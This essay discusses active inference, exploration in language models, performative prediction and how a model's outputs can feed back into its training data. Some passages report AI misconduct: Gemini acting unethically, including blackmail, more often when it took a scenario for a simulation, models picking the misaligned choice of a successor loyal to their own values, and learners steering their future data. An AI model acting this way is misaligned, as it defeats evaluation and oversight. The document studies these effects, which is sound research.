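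The information term would discourage such neglect. Suppose an agent initially treats every payout rate as equally likely. If one button has failed on its only press, the agent estimates its payout rate at 33%, and another press has an expected information gain of 0.137 nats. If a second button has paid out 20 times in 50 presses, the estimate is 40% and the expected gain is only 0.010 nats. Looking one press ahead, the agent would return to the neglected button if it preferred a payout to no payout by less than about 1.8 nats, or odds of 6 to 1. With a stronger preference, it would press the familiar one. The amount of exploration that active inference predicts therefore depends on the agent's preferences, which researchers need to estimate separately to test the theory properly.

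The only setup that explored well used GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each button's results and step-by-step reasoning. Over 40 games of 200 rounds, its rewards were comparable to those of Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that picks each option with the probability that it is the best. Without the summary, the same setup failed. Perhaps GPT-4 couldn't work out the averages from a list of results, or perhaps it could but didn't base its choices on them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that outside software can't easily supply a useful summary in complicated environments, where few situations repeat.

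The evidence for this success is limited. Because GPT-4 was slow and expensive, the team tested it with only ten of their prompt designs in the main experiment, mostly for ten games each. Rewards alone were too noisy at this scale to distinguish good performance from bad, so the comparison relied on how often a model stopped choosing the best button or failed to narrow its choices.

### Knowing what to try, and not trying it

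*LLMs are Greedy Agents*, by Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), examined whether models fail to work out the right choice or fail to act on it. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models to apply the upper confidence bound rule to slot-machine problems. The rule adds a bonus to each option's average payoff, larger for options the player has rarely tried, so it favours uncertain options much as the information term does.

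The model's written reasoning was correct 87% of the time. But even after reasoning correctly, it chose the option with the best average so far in 58% of cases and the one the rule recommended in only 21%. Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap. In an active inference agent, the score of each plan determines how likely the agent is to choose it. This model wrote down scores that included a value for uncertainty, but its choices mostly didn't follow them.

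The smallest Gemma model also tended to copy whichever action appeared most often in its context, much as GPT-3 favoured familiar machines. The largest mostly avoided this but still chose greedily. Text prediction can explain the copying, but the greedy choices are harder to explain that way because the models responded to rewards and not just to repetition.

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, by Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), found a different problem in Little Alchemy 2, a game where players combine elements to discover new ones, such as water and earth to make mud. The study compared models with human players on two strategies. One is to choose elements the player has rarely tried, which reduces uncertainty. The other, which the study calls empowerment, is to choose elements that seem likely to lead to many further combinations.

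People balanced the two strategies, whereas the traditional models relied mainly on uncertainty. Most models discovered fewer elements than people did, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 discovered more. Pan and colleagues also found that one model represented uncertainty in earlier layers than empowerment. They suggest that such models settle on a choice before they have processed where it might lead.

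This result need not conflict with the greedy behaviour on slot machines, because the two games reward different things. A slot-machine player must give up a likely payout to learn about an uncertain option. In Little Alchemy, repeating a known combination gains nothing, so a player loses little by trying a new one. Seeking novelty there shows that uncertainty can influence a model's choices, but not that the model would give up reward to reduce it. The success of o1 does suggest that systems pretrained on text can overcome the failures of earlier models.

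### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration in more recent models. The player gets a set of unfamiliar games without instructions and has to find out by acting what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. People can solve every game. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% using the foundation's Standard harness, the software through which a model plays.

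A model can't do this well by repeating the first thing that works, so current models must be able to gather and use information in some unfamiliar environments. That disproves any general claim, based on GPT-3 or GPT-4, that language models can't explore, but it doesn't show that they explore for the reason active inference gives.

The score depends on more than exploration, since a player also has to interpret what it sees, remember what each action did, infer rules from a few examples and plan a route to the goal. Memory alone might make a large difference. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The model was the same, so the 37-point difference can't come from a stronger learned tendency to explore.

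A model could even score higher while exploring less. If it correctly guesses the rules from similar games, it has less to find out, and both theories predict that it will explore less. The total also doesn't distinguish actions taken to learn something from actions taken to make progress, since pressing an unknown button can do both.

Understanding the rules of these games also helps the player win, so a reward maximiser could seek information too. A more revealing game would include a lever that visibly controlled something but had no effect on winning. Researchers could tell the player that the lever wouldn't help it win, and vary how many moves it took to try it. A reward maximiser that believed them would leave the lever alone. An agent that minimised expected free energy would try it if that took few enough moves, and stop once it knew what the lever did.

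### Learning to explore from rewards

Reinforcement learning can produce exploration even when its objective has no term for information. In the two-move game with the cue, attempts that begin by reading the cue average 0.8 points, and those that begin by choosing an arm average 0.64. Training on the total reward therefore makes the model more likely to read the cue first.

Schmied and colleagues trained their models in this way, on reasoning the models had written themselves. The models then explored more, and their actions more often matched their conclusions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers learned to explore new problems by training on records of reinforcement learning agents or on expert demonstrations. Those transformers were trained specifically to explore, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested general-purpose models without further training.

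If current agents have learned to explore from rewards, they should explore most in situations like those where exploring was rewarded in training. A coding agent that was rewarded for fixing programs, and never trained with a user who could answer questions, might read error logs carefully but rarely ask what a user wants. An agent that minimised expected free energy would favour asking whenever it was uncertain and the answer would be informative, even if asking had never been rewarded in training.

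But a habit of inspecting things can spread beyond the situations that produced it, so a model might also pull the useless lever without calculating how much it would learn. Researchers could check this by varying how informative the lever was. If the model pulled a lever with a known effect as often as one with an unknown effect, that would indicate a habit. If it pulled the lever only while the effect was uncertain, and gave up more to do so when there was more to learn, it would be behaving much more like an active inference agent.

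### Adding curiosity from outside

Developers can also leave the language model as it is and have a separate program calculate the value of information. *BED-LLM*, by Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), does this for asking questions. It repeatedly picks the question with the highest expected information gain about whatever the system is trying to find out, using probabilities derived from the language model. The gain from asking a question is

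Gain = H[answer] − E[H[answer | hypothesis]]

where H is entropy. The first term is how uncertain the answer is now, and the second is how uncertain it would remain if the system knew which hypothesis was true.

Suppose eight equally likely animals remain in a game of twenty questions. If four of them are mammals, "Is it a mammal?" has an expected information gain of 0.693 nats, because either answer rules out half the animals. "Is it a giraffe?" has an expected gain of only 0.377 nats. A yes would identify the animal, but seven times out of eight the answer is no, which rules out only one animal.

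Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on the game twenty questions and on working out a user's preferences. It did substantially better than simply prompting the model to ask questions. The models could therefore supply useful probabilities but didn't fully use them when choosing questions themselves. Schmied and colleagues found a similar gap, but in this method outside software makes up for it.

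Even GPT-3 could sometimes identify the more informative of two questions. Binz and Schulz gave it a story about a boy who is often late for school and asked which question would best reveal why. In one version, the usual cause was a broken bicycle, while in the other there were many causes, half of them involving something he couldn't find. GPT-3 picked the more informative question in both versions, but the story came from a published experiment that it might have seen in training. On a well-known card puzzle, it chose the right cards when they were presented in the usual order but chose a wrong one when the order changed.

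BED-LLM uses only the information-gain half of expected free energy, because the user's task already determines what is worth knowing. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* treats this kind of experimental design as one special case of expected free energy, and Bayesian decision theory as another, in which only preferences count.

A full active inference planner would use both halves. *The Missing Reward* (Wen, 2025) proposes one in which the language model is the generative model. The language model would suggest possible world states and plans, and the system would choose the plan with the lowest expected free energy. Earlier active inference systems mostly handled small problems because engineers had to specify by hand how each state produces observations. A language model could supply much of this knowledge from its training.

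Wen gives the example of a laboratory assistant that sees an indicator turn yellow, a sign that its mixture has become acidic. Measuring the acidity and then correcting it carefully has an expected free energy of 0.2, compared with 0.4 for asking a person and 0.6 for adding a strong base immediately, so the assistant measures first. These numbers are only illustrative, as the paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. A reward maximiser that planned ahead to avoid damage would also have reason to measure first.

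Developers still have to decide which outcomes the system should prefer, although Wen presents the approach as a way to remove the need for people to design rewards. The assistant avoids spills because someone gave it a preference against them. *Active Inference for Self-Organizing Multi-LLM Systems*, which applied expected free energy to a system of several language models, also used a set of preference values. Stating preferences over outcomes may still be easier than designing a reward.

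Such a planner also depends on the model's probabilities being accurate. If a model assigns 99% probability to one of two arms being the good one, a perfect cue has an expected information gain of only 0.056 nats, compared with 0.693 nats if it assigns 50% to each. An overconfident model would therefore make its planner undervalue information when checking would be most useful. This is a practical concern because the tests by Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models approximate Bayesian inference less well than base models do.

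A system built in this way can seek information as active inference predicts even if its language model has no such tendency. The whole system has preferences, beliefs and a rule that combines them, while the model provides only predictions. Researchers can find the source of the information seeking by setting the planner's information term to zero and offering the system information it cannot use. If the system stops seeking that information, the planner was the source; otherwise, the source is probably the model's suggestions.

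## Does a predictor start to steer the world once its outputs feed back to it?

Feedback lets a predictor's outputs change its later inputs, but this alone doesn't mean the predictor steers the world. A system steers its inputs if it produces outputs because of their effects on those inputs, and would produce different outputs if the effects were different. A language model retrained on text it helped shape adapts to its own influence but doesn't exploit it. To exploit it, the model needs training that gives it credit for changing the data.

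### The forecast

In 2023, Kulveit and colleagues predicted that the gap between a language model's actions and its learning would soon close. They named three routes, each faster than the one before:

1. People publish a model's outputs on the web, and the text ends up in the next model's training corpus.
2. Developers fine-tune later versions of a model on its conversations with users.
3. Continuous online learning updates the model directly from its outputs and the users' replies.

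They expected developers to pursue this because customers want models that adapt quickly and work independently. They also forecast that models would become more self-aware and develop a drive to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody intended either effect.

Their argument about self-awareness uses the example of a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras. If she learns her hair colour, she can look for herself on the screens, but she can find herself more easily by waving a hand and seeing which figure waves. Text about a model is like the hair colour, and feedback from its outputs is like the wave.

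*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* illustrates the second side effect with a model that finds a very good way to explain a formula. Many people learn the explanation from the chatbot, and it spreads to papers and blogs. The next training run then reinforces the computation that produced the explanation. The post labels this part "speculative" and warns against describing it as the model wanting something.

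In this example, the explanation spreads because people find it useful. But the forecast that a drive to reduce prediction error will emerge holds only if training favours outputs because they make later text easier to predict.

### A prediction that changes its own target

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide the mathematics to test whether feedback makes a predictor steer the world. They call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the customer a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

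Suppose writers left to themselves choose "movie" over "film" 60% of the time. Half of them now follow a writing assistant, which suggests "movie" with probability p. The word's true frequency becomes

q = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5p

If the assistant starts at p = 0.9, writers use "movie" 75% of the time. A model retrained on their text predicts 0.75, which lowers the frequency to 67.5%. The next model predicts 0.675, and each round halves the distance to 0.6, where the process settles. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, because a model trained on the data it helps produce would make the same predictions.

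The loss at this point is 0.673 nats per word, but the assistant could do better. If it predicted 0.8, writers would use "movie" 70% of the time, and the loss would be

−0.7 ln 0.8 − 0.3 ln 0.2 = 0.639

This prediction is too high by 10 percentage points, which adds 0.028 nats to the loss. But a word that people use 70% of the time is easier to predict than one they use 60% of the time, which lowers the loss by 0.062 nats. The best prediction is about 0.82, with a loss of 0.638 nats.

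Plain retraining never reaches it, because the loss calculation leaves out the effect of p on the next corpus. At p = 0.8, the corpus uses "movie" 70% of the time, so moving p towards 0.7 lowers the loss on that corpus.

The difference provides a test for steering. The table varies the share of writers who follow the assistant.

| Share who follow | Where retraining settles | Loss there | Best prediction | Loss there |
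|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.60 | 0.673 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.65 | 0.671 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.82 | 0.638 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.96 | 0.454 |

A retrained model ends up at the same point however much influence it has. If it were steering, it would move further from the writers' own habits as its influence grew. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs an example in which the stable point likewise doesn't depend on the strength of the feedback. It also describes a case in which retraining settles at the point with the highest loss.

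Repeated retraining doesn't always settle on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl everywhere) and the data don't change too much when the model changes. But suppose an app predicts a traffic jam with probability p, and so many drivers avoid the road that the true probability becomes 1 − p. If the app starts at 0.9, it will predict 0.1 after retraining, then 0.9 again, and never reach the stable value of 0.5. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) adds that retraining can reach different stable points from different starting points.

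A different loss function would probably not remove the incentive to steer. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes, as long as her report doesn't affect the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that when her report does affect the outcome, proper rules can reward her for manipulating the world. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that a suitable rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to an accurate one if there are only two outcomes and the report's influence on them is limited. The paper also proves that no rule can do this for more than two outcomes, and a language model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens.

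### Which training gives credit for influence

An incentive to steer matters only if training can change the model's behavior in response to it. Suppose a chatbot learns online from users' replies. When it asks "Is that clear?", 90% of users say yes and the rest say no, so the average surprise of a perfect prediction is 0.325 nats. When it asks what they would like to change, ten replies are equally likely, so the average surprise is 2.303 nats. Ordinary training on the replies teaches the model these probabilities but doesn't affect which question it asks. If a developer instead rewarded the whole exchange for having predictable replies, the chatbot would learn to always ask "Is that clear?"

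Even continuous online learning, the fastest of the three routes, therefore needn't produce steering. It depends on how the training assigns credit.

| Training method | Credit for changing later data? |
|---|---|
| Next-token training on a fixed corpus | No |
| Retraining on a corpus that includes earlier outputs | No, although the outputs change the corpus |
| Choosing among models by how well each later predicts its own users | Yes |
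| Reinforcement learning over a whole conversation or task | Yes, if the change affects the reward |

Hubinger and colleagues assume that a pure predictor is myopic, meaning that it makes each prediction as accurate as it can, without trying to make later predictions easier. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners designed to be myopic stay that way. They call an incentive hidden from a learner if the learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there.

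In their first test, a learner predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero, so the most accurate prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes easy to predict. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error now but makes the error smaller later. A learner fails the test if it accepts the larger error now to get the smaller one later.

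The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always raises the agent's reward by half a point in the current round but lowers its reward by a full point in the next. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 points per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent only on its immediate reward, so it should have defected.

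Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed the tests, even though the loss or reward was unchanged. Selection had favoured learners that happened to benefit from their own earlier outputs.

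Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, also cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even though it had no population and gave no weight to later rewards. Selection over a longer period therefore isn't the only cause. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so cooperation coincides with high rewards. The algorithm treats this correlation as an effect of the current action. This error resembles the self-delusion in the two-box game, where a player treated its own choice as evidence.

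The team's remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment so that each learner's investment benefits a different learner. It mostly worked in both tests, although in one setting the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The public web may act as a natural version of context swapping. Suppose one company's assistant raises the frequency of "movie" in public text to 70% by predicting it with probability 0.8. A rival model with no influence on the text can train on it, predict 0.7 and get a loss of 0.611, lower than the assistant's 0.639. Choosing between the models by their loss on public text would therefore favour the rival. Private conversation data doesn't give this protection against steering, because each model mainly influences its own users.

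Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed both what users liked and which users stayed. Population-based training made its predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly accurate before it can exploit the incentive. Context swapping didn't help here. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so they tested how the training method changed it, not whether real recommenders cause it.

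### What spreads and what disappears

Retraining can still change a lineage of models a great deal without crediting any model for the effects of its outputs. For example, a model might give two explanations of a formula, A and B, equally often. If readers are twice as likely to repeat A as B, and each new model only learns to predict what readers repeated from the last one, the odds of A over B become 2 to 1 after one round and 32 to 1 after five.

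This is the maths example from *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, and it shows that the pull towards steering the world described in that paper can occur. The process has the form of KL-regularised reinforcement learning, with readers' judgements as the reward, so successive models trained only to predict could gradually acquire something like a preference.

But this process favours whatever people copy, which won't necessarily make text more predictable. A provocative claim may spread because it draws many different replies, making the next corpus harder to predict. The forecast that a drive to minimise error will emerge holds only if the process selects for a more predictable world, and it selects for popularity instead.

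*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models a loop in which outputs also shape users' preferences, users select outputs by those preferences, and developers retrain the model on the selection. It cites earlier work by Wei and Zhang showing that the loop can drift systematically away from what users really prefer, either because the selection is noisy or because someone steers the loop by manipulating the selection.

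Model collapse is a different effect of the same feedback. A 2024 study by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that when developers train models indiscriminately on model-written text, rare events disappear and the models' output narrows, as *Context Collapse* (2026) describes. Chance alone can make rare events disappear. If a model uses a word once per thousand words, a sample of a thousand words has a 37% chance of not containing it. A new model trained only on that sample by counting words would give the word a probability of zero, so it would never produce it.

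When each model in a lineage is trained on the previous model's outputs, a word can vanish because a sample happened to miss it, not because dropping it benefited any model. The narrower text that results is easier to predict, so loss on the lineage's own outputs may fall, and the lineage may look as if it were steering towards predictability.

Researchers disagree about how serious collapse is for language models in practice. *Context Collapse* cites a theoretical result that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. *SynthSentry* (2026) describes other analyses that find conditions under which repeated retraining stays stable. Fresh human text helps because it can restore what earlier models lost. In the "movie" example, the writers who ignore the assistant keep pulling the frequency back to 60%.

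### Reading about AI

A model's training text also contains predictions about AI systems, which the model may fulfil by learning from them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and saw about 550 billion tokens, and the four main versions differed in what they read about AI:

- An unfiltered version read ordinary web text.
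- A filtered version read the same text after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. The list flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data.
- A third version read ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly, about 1% of the total.
- A fourth read ordinary text plus a similar quantity of documents in which AI systems face the same temptations and behave well.

Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the assistant's own values, which is the misaligned choice. The figures show how often each base model picked the misaligned action.

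| What the model read about AI | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The good stories had by far the largest effect, which carried over to scenarios the team had written no documents for and persisted after post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the post-trained fourth model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered one.

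The evidence that bad stories make models worse is weaker. A model that picked at random would be wrong 50% of the time, so the 51% may reflect near-random choice more than a disposition to misbehave. The added stories had no effect on scenarios without matching documents. After post-training, the model trained on them did better than the unfiltered one, though bad stories added only late in pretraining had a more lasting effect. The drop from 45% to 31% after filtering is better evidence that ordinary discussion of AI does some harm.

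The models were small, and the team trained each version only once because a run took about 20,000 hours on an H100 graphics processor. The team also tested the models by having them state a single choice instead of letting them act. Post-training didn't include the reinforcement learning that developers use for reasoning models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would persist after such training.

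The study shows that text about AI can affect a model's behaviour, which is half of a feedback loop. To complete the loop, that behaviour would have to affect what people write about AI, and their writing would have to reach the next model. A scandal involving a chatbot could plausibly do this. But none of the models in the study gained anything by matching the stories. Any steering came from Tice and colleagues, who decided what the synthetic documents should contain and had other language models write them.

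### Language models as self-predictors

The 2026 post *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* describes feedback within a single agent, which takes seconds. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it. For example, someone who believes she will pick up a glass of water normally does. The post defines a goal as an outcome that the predictor considers probable and that depends on its actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal because she considers it likely and it depends on her picking up the glass. "The sun will rise" is not a goal because it doesn't depend on her actions. Neither is "I will freeze", which does depend on them but which she considers unlikely.

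The definition fits a language-model agent. If a model gives high probability to the command that runs a program's tests, the software samples the command and runs it, and the prediction comes true. By the same standard, the writing assistant's forecast is only partly an action, because raising p by 0.1 raises the word's frequency by 0.05.

But accuracy can't explain why the agent runs the tests. "I will run the tests" and "I will skip the tests" each come true if the agent believes them, so the prediction would be accurate either way. Richard Ngo's *Agents as webs of beliefs*, on which the self-predictor account draws, says that forming an identity often means choosing between several self-fulfilling beliefs, and that Bayesian updating can't describe that choice.

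Active inference makes the choice by holding the belief in the desired outcome artificially high. Ngo shows the difficulty with a runner who has a 36% chance of winning a race if she trains and a 4% chance if she doesn't. She thinks it 25% likely that she will train, so her overall chance is

0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.12

Suppose she fixes her belief in winning at 0.28. She can make her beliefs consistent by raising her probability of training to 0.75, and she then trains with that probability. But if she wants to win, she should train with probability 1. If she instead fixes her belief in winning at 0.5, no probability of training makes her beliefs consistent, so she has to distort her beliefs about how much training helps.

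Ngo's solution replaces the fixed belief with a "drive", a gentle upward push on the probability of winning. Evidence constrains the 36% and the 4%, but nothing constrains the probability of training, so the push can raise it almost to 1. The runner then takes the right action without false beliefs. The drive is an addition to prediction, and Ngo suggests that evolution supplied such drives in people. In a language model, the obvious candidate for their source is reward during post-training.

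On the rival account, reward directly explains the goals of present agents. Reinforcement learning makes whatever led to reward more likely. A commenter on the post *Physics of RL* argues that training on varied tasks may favour general patterns such as reward-seeking, because these patterns help in every task.

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* supports its view with tests that Google's interpretability team ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro in artificial scenarios. Gemini often noticed that a scenario was artificial but behaved unethically anyway. It behaved unethically more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or simulation, and less often when it suspected a trap. The post argues that an agent with a stable preference between, say, blackmail and deletion wouldn't vary in this way, but a predictor would, because it would do whatever makes the most coherent story.

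Reward could produce the same pattern, because a model that earned reward in training by working out what each task called for would also treat a puzzle differently from a trap. The rival account requires only habits that training reinforced, not a preference that stays the same in every context.

Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment slightly favours the reward account. Coherence would require the reasoning models to continue the planted errors, but they didn't, though their extra computation could also explain this.

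A more direct experiment would set reward against coherence. Researchers could train two copies of an agent, rewarding them for opposite choices, then put both in a story that clearly calls for one of those choices. If both copies followed the story, the self-predictor account would explain the result better. Reward would be the better explanation if each copy made the choice it was trained to make and adapted its plans to do so.

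The two accounts may also describe different stages of the same process. Post-training changes which beliefs about itself a model can easily sustain, and the model then acts on them. The post says that self-predictors with enough computing power might come close to maximising a utility function. Many worries about steering concern long-term goals, but the post says it has no full explanation for these, such as an athlete's goal of winning an Olympic medal that they at first think unlikely.

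### The three routes in 2026

The first route is in use, mainly because developers deliberately train models on generated text. Tice and colleagues had models from several companies write 11 billion tokens of training text, and *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) presents software for generating synthetic data. But the model then gets back text that developers selected, not the effects its answers had on the world. Accidental return through the web is harder to measure. *SynthSentry* reports that none of the studies of model collapse it reviews provides a procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled corpus is contaminated with generated text.

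The second route was at least partly open by 2025, when the consumer terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic allowed the companies to train on users' chats, subject to each user's settings. Outsiders can't see how much of this material the companies train on or how they filter it.

Some narrow products use continuous online learning. In 2025, Cursor, which makes a code editor, described updating its autocomplete model several times a day according to whether programmers accepted its suggestions. This is the fast feedback loop Kulveit and colleagues had in mind, but it trains the model with reward, so the model learns to make suggestions that people accept and to make none when they probably wouldn't. Companies still mostly release general-purpose chatbots as fixed versions.

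The forecast that developers would shorten the feedback loop for commercial reasons has held up fairly well. The forecast about self-awareness is harder to judge. Chat models do react differently to their own text, but G. and Lindsey's results suggest that this doesn't depend on feedback from their outputs. Newer corpora also contain far more text about chatbots, which a model could use to identify itself without observing the effects of its outputs. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* suggests that a model may deny having a rich self because training taught it to hide one, which would make claims about self-awareness even harder to test.

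A version of Tice and colleagues' experiment could settle the question for small models. One model would train on a corpus that included its predecessor's outputs and people's responses to them, and another on a corpus that included the same amount of material from an unrelated model. If the first model were then better at recognising its own outputs, that would support the forecast.

Evidence for a drive to make the world predictable comes only from simulations, such as those of Krueger and colleagues, in which the researchers set up conditions that let selection favour it. To look for it in a deployed model, a developer could vary how many users see the model's suggestions and retrain a separate copy on each group's text. If the drive exists, copies with more influence should predict words less accurately but push their users towards more uniform writing, as in the right-hand columns of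 the "movie" table. If every copy settled on the word frequencies its users would have chosen anyway, the copies would have influenced their users without steering them.
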